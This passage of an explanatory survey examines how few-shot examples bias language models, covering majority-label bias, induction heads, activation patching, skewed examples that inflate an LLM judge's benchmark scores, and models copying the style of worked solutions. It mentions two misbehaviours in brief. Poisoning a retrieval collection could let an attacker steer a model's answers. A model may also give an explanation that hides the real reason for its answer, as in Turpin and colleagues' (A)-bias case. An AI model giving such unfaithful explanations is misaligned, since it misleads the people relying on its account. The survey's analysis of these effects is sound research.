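One likely mechanism is the induction head, a kind of attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads contribute to in-context learning in general, including looser kinds of matching, and that they work on unfamiliar material as long as the statistics of the earlier text are representative of what follows. The examples in a one-label prompt may not be representative. "Cat" has followed the colon eight times, so copying whatever came after the colon gives "cat" again, regardless of the new description.

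To find where this happens in the network, Liu used activation patching, which transplants part of one computation into another. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the internal representation it receives from the one below. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with balanced examples and store the outputs of its attention heads at chosen layers.
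2. Run it on the one-label prompt with the same test description, and replace the outputs at those layers with the stored ones.
3. Measure how far the probability of "dog" moves towards its value in the balanced run.

The result is a recovery score:

recovery = (P_patched − P_one-label) / (P_balanced − P_one-label)

A recovery of 0% means that patching made no difference, and 100% means that it restored the balanced result. In Pythia-1B, the probability of "dog" was 0.048 when every example had the same label and 0.443 when the labels were balanced. Patching three of the 16 layers raised it to 0.431, a recovery of about 97% (Liu reports 98.4%). The average recovery over all 560 possible sets of three layers was only 18%, so the effect depends on which layers are patched.

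Patching can show that a component is able to carry an effect, but not that the effect depends on it. Patching in the outputs of just four attention heads restored 88% of the gap. But when Liu switched off the heads that seemed to push most strongly towards "cat", the model still answered "cat". Other parts of the network apparently compensated, so removing a few heads would not fix the problem.

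### Correct answers in the middle layers

Liu then used a technique called the logit lens to find the layer at which the wrong answer appears. A language model normally converts only its last internal state into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state after an earlier layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, layers 9 to 11 of 16 favoured "dog" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, even with eight "cat" labels in the prompt. By layer 14 the figure was zero. Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer but later layers override it.

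Two details weaken this conclusion. Accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, so correct answers are lost in the later layers even without one-sided examples. The measure also covers only dog descriptions, so a layer that favoured "dog" over "cat" for every input would score 100%. Ruling this out would require the same measurement for cat descriptions.

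An earlier experiment gives firmer evidence of the same pattern. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with consistently swapped labels, on 14 classification datasets with balanced labels. They scored each answer relative to the model's typical preference on that dataset, so a layer could not score well merely by favouring one label. In all 11 models, accuracy with correct and swapped labels was similar up to a certain layer, then diverged. For GPT-J, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

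GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones. Skipping every layer after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels to 47.7% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5 points. The later layers therefore did some harm, but skipping them recovered only about 10 of the 28 points lost. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX, stopping early recovered less than three points. These results only partly support the claim that the middle layers hold the right answer.

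Halawi and colleagues traced part of the loss in accuracy to what they call false induction heads. These heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the test input, then raise the probability of those labels. If the prompt pairs vegetables with the label "sport" and the test input is "beet", such a head attends to the labels of the earlier vegetables and makes "sport" more likely. Disabling five of these heads in GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with exchanged labels by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy on correct prompts. Disabling five random heads barely helped. Liu's prompts would make the copying even simpler, because all eight examples have the same label.

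### Whether always answering "cat" is sound inference

Eight "cat" labels in a row are evidence for the rule "always answer cat". Suppose the only other candidate is the rule "name the animal", and the author picks a cat or a dog at random for each example. The eight labels are certain under "always answer cat" but have a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, under "name the animal", so they multiply the odds of "always answer cat" by 256.

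The prediction then depends on how implausible the constant rule was initially. If the odds against it start at 1,000 to 1, naming the animal remains the better guess by about 4 to 1, but if they start at 100 to 1, the constant rule wins by more than 2 to 1. The evidence for the constant rule is even stronger if some of the eight descriptions are of dogs, because "name the animal" could produce the labels only by mistake. Liu describes the balanced prompts used for patching as having correct labels, which suggests that some labels in the one-label prompts were wrong. Liu also accepts that, on a Bayesian account, identical labels strongly support a constant answer.

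Even the sudden drop in Qwen3-8B fits this account. One correct "dog" label rules out "always answer cat", so a perfect reasoner choosing between the two rules would switch at once from always answering "cat" to naming the animals. The model's 42% with seven "cat" labels is harder to justify, since it is about half its score with balanced labels. A third rule, such as "usually answer cat", might explain some of the shortfall.

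The effect of position is even harder to justify. If the order of the examples is arbitrary, a "dog" label is equally good evidence in first or last place, yet moving it from first to last changed the accuracy from 0% to 100%. If the rule might have changed partway through, that could justify giving recent examples more weight, as with the coin flips, but it would hardly justify ignoring the first example entirely.

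Liu's main argument against sound inference comes from a test with nonsense labels, in which each of the eight examples was labeled "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb". The four models tested gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu reasons that varied nonsense labels are not evidence of any coherent task, so a Bayesian model should have gone back to the sensible answer. In Liu's view, models treat the words in the label position as a complete list of permitted answers.

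The nonsense labels do not settle the matter, because a probability of 0.2% for "dog" is striking only if the word was likely without the examples. In Liu's test with four animals, three models gave the correct animal a probability of only 0.0% to 0.2% when the prompt contained no examples. A base model is unlikely to continue a bare description and a colon with the name of an animal, so the nonsense examples had almost no probability to suppress.

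It is also reasonable to expect another nonsense word. Statisticians often estimate the chance that the next item will be new by the share of items seen exactly once (the Good–Turing estimate). The eight labels here are drawn from five words, three of which appear twice and two once. The estimate for a new word is 2/8, or 25%, which leaves 75% for the five words already seen, more than the models assigned them.

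In a version of the four-animal task with ordinary labels, Liu labelled the examples only "cat", "bird" and "fish", then tested descriptions of dogs. Pythia-1B gave "dog" a probability of only 3.5%, but Llama-3.2-1B gave it 34.5% and Qwen3-8B 40.9%, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% without examples. Llama and Qwen had evidently picked up that the task was to name the animal, and applied this to an animal the examples never named. They still gave "dog" a lower probability than when it was among the labels, so the labels in the examples influence these two models' answers without limiting them to those labels.

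Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. But recognising a dog and deciding what to write are separate steps. A person told to answer "cat" to every question still notices that the description is of a dog. A correct answer in the middle layers followed by "cat" at the end is therefore consistent with either the constant rule or a fault.

A prompt meant to produce a classifier is still biased if its eight examples all happen to be cats, even if the model's inference from them was reasonable. In another of Liu's tests, the labels were "very positive" and "very negative". When all eight examples were "very positive", nothing in them separated the format from the sentiment, and the models picked up both the two-word format, which the prompt's author presumably wanted, and a tendency to answer "positive", which the author may not have wanted.

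Systems that retrieve examples similar to each input can unintentionally produce prompts whose examples all have the same label. In these prompts, the shared label is also evidence about the input, since a description whose eight closest matches are all cats is probably of a cat. The risk is greatest when an unusual input's closest matches belong to another class. Liu adds that an attacker who can plant documents in the collection could use the same effect to control the model's answer.

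In Turpin and colleagues' prompts, a model could reasonably guess (A) because every earlier answer was (A), and an honest explanation would give that as the reason. An explanation that instead defends the content of option (A) misrepresents how the model chose its answer, even when the guess was sensible.

### Constant answers from balanced examples in diffusion models

A model can also settle on one answer when the examples have different answers. Guo and Yuan call this label collapse, and looked for it in both ordinary and diffusion language models. A diffusion model starts from masked positions and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. The table gives the share of test sentences for which each model chose the first label of the pair, after eight examples that alternated between the two labels. The first label was correct for half of the test sentences.

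| Labels | LLaDA (diffusion) | iLLaDA (diffusion) | LLaDA-Instruct (diffusion) | Llama 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| safe / unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |

Diffusion did not prevent the collapse, and the label words mattered more than the type of model. All five models leaned towards "circle" before they saw any examples, and examples barely changed that. With "positive" and "negative", the two diffusion base models started with similar leans, 77% for LLaDA and 70% for iLLaDA. Examples corrected the lean only in iLLaDA, which then labelled 87% to 96% of the sentences correctly. Guo and Yuan attribute the difference to what the two models learned in training.

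The result for "safe" and "unsafe" is the hardest to explain as a reasonable reading of the examples. Without examples, iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe". With four or more, it answered "unsafe" every time, in all 51 combinations of example number and order that Guo and Yuan tried. Those prompts had either equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" examples or one more "safe" example, so no constant answer fit them.

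## A language model judge whose examples are mostly "yes"

A language model judge evaluates another model's answers, either by scoring each one or by choosing the best of several. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes how developers use judges to run benchmarks, produce training signals, decide whether a new version is ready for release and monitor deployed systems. Some judges' prompts include a few example answers with verdicts. On many benchmarks, the published score is the share of answers the judge accepts, so examples that make the judge more lenient raise the score even if the answers stay the same.

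Changes to a judge's instructions can have a similar effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. Asking for a verdict without reasoning and leaving out several other instructions lowered the overall score by 4.09 points. Telling the judge to put accuracy first hardly changed the score, but the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than when Yorke reran the same instructions.

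### The same answers judged with different examples

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether majority-label bias also affects a judge. An open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, answered questions about short video clips. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, then compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer, without access to the video. Its verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher probability.

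The questions came from NExT-QA, where reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where most are single words. Each example in the judge's prompt consisted of a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. The main comparison included four sets of four examples: one set with one "Yes" verdict, two sets with two, and one set with three.

Two annotators labelled 200 answers per dataset as a human reference, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. Ahmad and colleagues also checked that these answers were identical under every prompt, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge.

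| Dataset | "Yes" examples | Judge accepts | Humans accept | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
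| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

The judge accepted far more answers than the humans did when its prompt had three "Yes" examples, but its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs with three "No" examples.

The skew toward "Yes" examples changed the direction of the judge's errors much more than their number. On NExT-QA, the judge disagreed with the humans on 73 answers when given the "Yes"-heavy set and on 63 to 82 when given the others. With the other sets, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out, so the judge's overall acceptance rate was close to the humans' even though it was wrong on about a third of the answers.

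On the full NExT-QA test set, the "Yes"-heavy examples produced a score of 82.2%, compared with 53.6% to 57.9% for the other four-example sets. Someone comparing published results could easily mistake the higher score for a large improvement in the video model.

### Why only one direction had an effect

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples add to its leniency, while "no" examples must first cancel it. Independent evidence that judges can be lenient comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models judged feedback on faulty student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

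The judge in the video experiment shows little sign of such leniency. With balanced examples, it accepted fewer answers than the humans in three of four cases. With no examples, it accepted 55.1% of answers on the full NExT-QA test set and 77.7% on MSVD-QA, so it looks lenient only on MSVD-QA. Yet the mostly "yes" examples had a larger effect on NExT-QA. With those examples, the judge accepted 94% of the good answers there and rejected 24% of the bad ones, close to what Jain and colleagues found. With balanced examples, it accepted 63% to 68% of the good answers and rejected 54% to 62% of the bad ones. This judge's leniency seems to have come largely from the examples.

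A one-sided effect doesn't require a lenient judge. Let m be the log odds of "Yes" for an answer, and b the shift that the examples add. The judge accepts the answer when

m + b > 0

Suppose ten answers have m values of 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0, −0.3, −0.5, −0.8, −2.1 and −2.6. Without a shift, the judge accepts five. A shift of +1 raises this to eight, but a shift of −1 changes nothing, because all five accepted answers are well above zero. The effect of a shift depends on which side of the cut-off the borderline answers are on. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the log odds, and they present their account as an interpretation.

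### How much one skewed set can show

The result comes from a single set of four mostly "Yes" examples. Ahmad and colleagues took them all from NExT-QA's training data and reused them on new answers from MSVD-QA, so any peculiarity of those examples would affect the results on both datasets. The evidence that "No" examples have no effect is equally weak, and a prompt with only "No" examples might still lower the score.

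The "Yes"-heavy set also had two questions about the timing of events, while the other sets in the comparison had one. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the judge's scores differ by only about nine points between kinds of question, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. But the nine-point difference is between the questions being judged, and the kind of question in the examples could have a different effect. A fixed order within each set also doesn't rule out recency bias, since the last verdict may differ between sets.

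Prompts with one example offer some further support. The two sets with a "Yes" example averaged 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than the two with a "No" example. One of the "Yes" sets had the usual mix of questions. On NExT-QA, however, the other "Yes" set scored slightly below one of the "No" sets.

Another limit is the quality of the judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

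κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the "Yes"-heavy set on NExT-QA, the judge and the humans agreed on 63.5% of answers. Given how often each accepted answers, they would agree on 54.7% by chance, so kappa is about 0.19. Kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across all the prompts tested, compared with 0.69 between the two annotators.

An equation from Jain and colleagues shows what such a weak judge does to a benchmark score. If g is the true share of good answers, the judge's acceptance rate is

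g × (share of good answers accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of bad answers accepted)

If the two shares stay constant, a ten-point rise in g raises the score by ten points times the difference between the shares. That is 1.7 to 3.6 points for the eight rows in the table. With this judge, a substantial improvement in the video model would therefore move the score much less than the change to "Yes"-heavy examples did.

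### Scores from a single draw of examples

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much the score depends on which examples they drew, by running the full test sets with five different one-example prompts. Scores ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on NExT-QA and from 65.0% to 78.7% on MSVD-QA. The example's verdict explains only part of this variation, since the two "No" examples gave MSVD-QA scores 12 points apart. In these runs they also showed the examples to the video model, so some of the variation may come from differences in its answers.

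Over all five draws, the prompt with an example scored an average of 5.9 points higher on NExT-QA than a prompt with no examples. The scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the standard error of the average is 6.8 / √5, or about 3.0. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2.6 to +14.3 points, which includes zero, so the five draws don't clearly show that an example helps. The first draw scored 16.1 points higher, which on its own would look like strong evidence that it does.

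Four-example prompts were much steadier than one-example prompts. Leaving out the "Yes"-heavy set, their scores differed by 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA. Reducing the standard error to one point on NExT-QA would take about 46 draws of one example, but only about four draws of four examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) also supports using several examples. It compared judges given zero to fifteen random examples with human annotators, and in most cases the results changed little beyond three to five examples.

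Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that the draws share. If a developer always picks examples from a strong system's output, most of the example verdicts will be "Yes" in every draw, and the scores may agree closely but all be too high. Even one skewed set can distort the average, as on NExT-QA, where including the "Yes"-heavy set raises the mean four-example score from 56.0% to 61.3%.

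### Results from larger judges

Llama-3.1-8B is a small judge, and larger ones appear less sensitive to their examples. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade 72 essays, using prompts with one to three example essays in every ordered combination of high, medium and low grades. In the three-example prompts, the last example's grade influenced the scores more than the number of examples with each grade did. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, Yoshida's regression implies that ending with a high-graded essay instead of a low-graded one raised the scores by almost 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For every version of GPT-4, the difference was below 0.1.

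The majority effect sometimes reversed. In the same version of GPT-3.5, additional low-graded examples slightly raised scores once the regression accounted for the last grade. One possible reason is contrast, since an average essay may look better beside weak ones.

Lail and Markham gave GPT-5.4 one scored example before it rated four responses to the same request, and counted how often it gave the best response the highest score. Accuracy was 72.4% with a good response as the example, 73.8% with a poor one and 71.7% with no example. When they averaged eight ratings per response, the example made almost no difference. These results are reassuring for judges that rank responses, but they don't rule out the kind of inflation that Ahmad and colleagues found in acceptance rates, because a judge that became equally lenient towards all four responses would still rank them in the same order.

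### Balanced examples as a remedy

The usual advice is to give each label an equal share of the examples. *TraceLLM* (2026) describes a way to combine this with other selection methods. For instance, a developer who wants four varied examples picks the two most varied positive ones and the two most varied negative ones. For a judge, this takes almost no extra work and avoids the mostly "yes" prompt that inflated the video scores.

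As Guo and Yuan's results showed, though, balanced examples don't guarantee balanced answers, and sometimes a one-sided prompt works better. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured the share of the model's answers that would have to change for its mix of answers to match the true mix. Without examples, this was 14.1%. A single "neutral" example raised it to 29.6%, while a single "entailment" example (one where the second sentence follows) lowered it to 0.7%. So a completely one-sided prompt almost removed the imbalance, apparently by offsetting a lean in the other direction. For Gemma 2, whose answers were already close to the true mix, any single example made the match worse.

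*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* raises a further doubt about balancing. The researchers placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at (A), then at (B), (C) and (D), and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. In their conclusion, they warn that spreading the correct letters evenly over the examples may worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. Position bias matters for judges that compare two answers, since a judge could favour an answer because it comes first.

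Their experiments don't test that claim directly. They used the standard five examples mentioned earlier, whose letters may be unevenly spread. With those examples, the gap grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B, from 8.6 to 19.8 in Qwen3-30B and from 1.6 to 10.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. It shrank in the other five models, three of which also have fewer than a trillion parameters. Testing balancing would require comparing even and uneven letters in otherwise similar examples.

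Reasoning before answering had a more consistent effect. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples, the gap was about five points or less in all eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed even less position bias in its thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning first, and the researchers describe such models as nearly immune. However, the extra reasoning takes time and computation, and the models were answering exam questions rather than judging other models' answers. Reasoning may also help less when the examples are one-sided. Balasubramanian and colleagues found reasoning models about as susceptible as others to examples whose correct answer always came first.

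Whatever examples a developer chooses, they need a sample of human verdicts to check the judge, and they can also use it to correct the score. Jain and colleagues estimated how often each judge accepts good and bad answers, then used their equation to calculate the true share of good ones. With human labels for five models' outputs, their largest error was 1.2%. The correction assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one system to the next. In the video experiment, those rates changed greatly when the examples changed, so a developer who edits the judge's examples would have to estimate them again.

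## Worked solutions whose style the model copies

A model can copy more from a worked solution to a mathematics problem than from a single label, including the layout, the order of steps, the level of detail and the way the result is stated. In one set of tests, correct solutions written by people lowered the accuracy of a model specialised in mathematics by about ten points. The same solutions helped a general-purpose model that sometimes gave an answer before working through the problem.

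### Solutions written by people and by the model itself

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, ran these tests on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They used three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mathstral-7B, which Mistral AI tuned for math reasoning. The human-written examples came from the dataset's training problems. To get examples in each model's own style, the researchers had each model solve all 7,500 training problems and kept the solutions with the right final answer. They drew between 1 and 16 examples at random and averaged the results over ten runs.

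These are the accuracies in percent. The ranges cover the different numbers of examples and, for human-written examples, prompts with and without an instruction about the answer format.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written examples | 72.0–74.2 | 81.3–87.6 | 78.0–80.3 |
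| The model's own solutions | 81.6–83.6 | 89.4–89.6 | 72.8–77.7 |
| Own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 84.8–85.5 | 91.1–91.6 | 81.1–84.4 |

The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with human-written examples, but its table lists 87.6% with four such examples. In all three rows with examples, a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number, so an unusual answer format did not count as a mistake.

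Mathstral lost about ten points with human-written examples and almost nothing with its own. The likeliest cause is the style of the solutions, since the two kinds of prompt differed mainly in who had written them. The mere presence of examples can't explain the loss, because both kinds of prompt had them. Errors in the examples can't explain it either. Mathstral's own solutions were probably the less reliable set, because the researchers had checked only their final answers, and some models' solutions reached the right number without justifying it. When the researchers filtered out solutions that looked incomplete, Mathstral's scores changed by at most 0.6 points.

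"Style" is a broad term here, covering wording, layout and the number of steps. The comparison is also flawed because Mathstral's own examples left out every problem it had failed to solve, so they were probably somewhat easier. A stricter test, which Pushkin and colleagues did not run, would rewrite the human solutions in Mathstral's layout and keep the same problems and steps.

Llama shows the opposite pattern. Human-written examples raised its accuracy by up to 13 points, apparently because they showed the reasoning before the answer. Its own solutions helped less, and its accuracy was lower with 16 of them than with one. In one problem, someone has 10 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of another drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Mathstral worked this out in six numbered steps, while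 Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through, then rejected it. When Llama wrote its solutions after the prompt "Let's think step by step", they became better examples than the human-written ones.

Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model that would not otherwise reason in steps, but a model that already does so gains little and still has to adapt to an unfamiliar style. This affects published results too. Mistral AI reported that Mathstral scored 77.1% on GSM8K with examples, but the model scored nine points higher with no examples and one added phrase. A new prompting method can look like a large improvement if its inventors compare it only with the lower score.

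### How many examples it takes to convey a format

GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, as in "#### 15". Benchmark scripts often look for this marker and count an answer without it as wrong. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same Qwen solutions twice, once using this marker and once using the follow-up prompt. The fourth column shows the marker score divided by the share of answers the script could read.

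| Examples | Answers the script could read | Score by marker | Correct among readable answers | Score by follow-up prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 86% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 14.7% | 84% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 52.8% | 88% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 72.9% | 87% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 95.4% | 81.1% | 85% | 84.5% |

Qwen solved about 86% of the problems regardless of the number of examples. The extra examples taught it to use the marker, though someone who saw only the third column would conclude that they had taught it mathematics. An instruction about the format taught the marker far more efficiently. With that instruction and one example, the marker score was 83.3%, higher than with 16 examples alone.

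With one example and the follow-up prompt, however, the instruction lowered Qwen's accuracy from 86.9% to 83.4%. Qwen also did slightly worse with 16 examples than with four, so its accuracy was lowest in the prompts where it used the dataset's format most consistently. This may be because Qwen copied the terse style of the dataset's solutions along with the marker. But Mathstral's accuracy rose slightly with the instruction, so the pattern may be particular to Qwen.

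### Gains that came from the scoring script

A similar scoring problem may have made examples look useful in other tests. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that a common evaluation script for GSM8K takes the last number in a response as the answer. Their prompts told the model to put its answer in a typeset box, and the script often misread boxed answers when the prompt had no examples. With this script, prompts with examples consistently scored higher. When the researchers changed the script to read the box, the prompt without examples scored higher than all the others.

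They traced the apparent gain by masking parts of the examples and scoring the answers with the old script. Replacing the questions with "xxx" lowered the scores somewhat, and replacing the solutions too lowered them further. Examples reduced to "So the answer is" and a number still helped, but masking that phrase as well returned the scores to the level without examples. Much of the gain therefore came from showing the model how to end its answer in a form the script could recognise. Min and colleagues found something similar in classification, where the format and label words mattered more than whether each input was paired with its correct label.

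With the corrected script, Cheng and colleagues tested several ways of choosing eight examples on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Recent models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, mostly did no better with examples than without. Solutions written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, worked better as examples than the dataset's solutions, but seldom beat a prompt with no examples. They also did not lead the smaller models to check and revise their reasoning as DeepSeek-R1 does. Even with the corrected script, examples substantially helped the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and older ones such as Llama 2 7B. The researchers suggest that these models could not reliably produce the intermediate steps on their own.

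Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" hardly changed the scores of the strongest models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such models largely ignore the examples, and note that the models' attention weights on them are low.

Their own error counts are evidence that the examples did affect the model. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of 1,319 questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but it got only 91 wrong both times. With the examples, 183 answers, about 14% of the test, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model that ignored its examples would have made nearly the same mistakes both times. The examples probably changed how Llama solved the problems without making it better at solving them.

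### Steps borrowed from a similar problem

A mismatch of style cannot fully explain the harm done by examples. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, including two that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The examples, chosen for their similarity to each test question, were also DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so these two models saw examples in the style they had learned.

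Accuracy still fell in all five models. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. The AIME figures are less precise because the competition has only 30 problems a year.

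Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to two faults. A model may treat the new problem as the same as the example and copy its steps, or it may fail to carry over the part of the method that would have helped. One of their cases involves 16 chairs in a row. In the test question, no occupied chair may have two occupied neighbours, so two people may sit side by side but three may not. The example dealt with pairs of neighbours, and the model applied the stricter rule that no two people may sit side by side. If eight chairs are filled, the stricter rule allows 9 arrangements, while the correct one allows 2,907.

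Another case is less convincing, because the step that Wang and colleagues present as wrongly copied may be correct. The test question asks about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, and the example had split the same digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18, which is true if each digit occurs once. The eight digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be even too, so the smallest nonzero difference is 22. That would leave one group with a sum of 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. The model may have taken the step from the example, but any mistake in its answer came from somewhere else.

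In a third case, from chemistry, the example followed a chain of reactions from one compound to the next, and the model applied the same kind of chain to a question that required identifying a compound from its spectra. The researchers hand-picked these cases and did not count how often copying occurred. The length of the examples may also have contributed, since the AIME solutions averaged more than 6,000 tokens.

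Some indirect evidence suggests that copying affects the final answer. Wang and colleagues had the model reason with one example in the prompt, then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and its own reasoning. The model did better than when the example stayed in the prompt throughout, but worse than when it never saw the example, so some of the harm evidently came through the reasoning.

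In a more elaborate procedure, the model compares the two problems, extracts the useful ideas from the example, and then solves the new problem without the example's solution in view. This raised the AIME accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model from 42.0% without examples to 48.0%. But it processes the question three times, and solving the problem three times without examples and taking the most common answer gave 46.7%. Most of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation.

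### Whether examples still harm newer models

Tests from 2026 show both gains and losses in accuracy from few-shot prompts. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets reasoning problems in altered versions of the real world, these prompts lowered accuracy for nearly all the models tested. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 2025 reasoning model, fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the altered rules.

In other tests, examples improved accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), eight examples raised accuracy on a set of easy logic problems from 96.5% to 98.0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 71.0% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both gains were almost the same when the researchers perturbed all eight examples, so the details of the solutions can't have mattered much. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared 12 models on classification and found average gains of 23.9 points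 for news and 3.4 for legal text. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that lost accuracy on both.

The newest commercial models tested gained most on an unfamiliar task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a model has to track positions on a graph and name the item two steps away. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. The researchers had suppressed its reasoning and asked for one-word answers, so the examples had no style of reasoning for it to copy, but they did contain information about the task that it could not have learned in training. A worked solution to a school mathematics problem contains little such information for a model that can already solve the problem, so style is the main thing left for it to copy.

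### Length as something to copy and as a clue

A model can copy the length of the worked solutions in its prompt. Yandex tested base models on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, and found that longer worked examples generally raised scores, though the effect differed between models. For harder problems, it left the examples out because they can limit how long a model reasons. This limit is to be expected in a model that continues a document. If every earlier solution ended after ten lines, the next one is likely to end there too, whether or not the problem is solved.

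Leaving out the examples is not always an option for a base model. Yandex reports that, without examples, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse than other base models on hard problems. For such models, it may be better to use examples about as long as the new problem's solution should be.

Models can also use the length of the inputs as a clue to the label. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave five open models 16 examples with balanced labels, using the longest available examples of one class and the shortest of the other. They then sorted the test inputs into six groups by length. When the long examples were labeled "yes" and the short ones "no", the models did worse on short inputs whose correct answer was "yes" and on long inputs whose correct answer was "no".

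The effect usually appeared with about eight examples and grew as the researchers added more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to cause it. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the effect did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. Balancing the labels does not prevent it, because the two classes were already equally common. Calibration does not prevent it either, because the bias depends on the input. Prompt writers can avoid it by including both long and short examples of each class.

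Schoch and Ji also used the effect to counteract a bias from fine-tuning without further training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data in which length predicted the label, then prompted it with examples that reversed this relationship.

### Copying the answer of the nearest example

A model can also copy its whole answer from one example that resembles the new case. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Z-ICL* by placing the test input among the examples. The inputs were product reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. When the duplicate had the correct label, GPT-J gave that label 90.8% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX 94.2%. When the duplicate had the wrong label, the two models repeated it 73.9% and 81.7% of the time, respectively.

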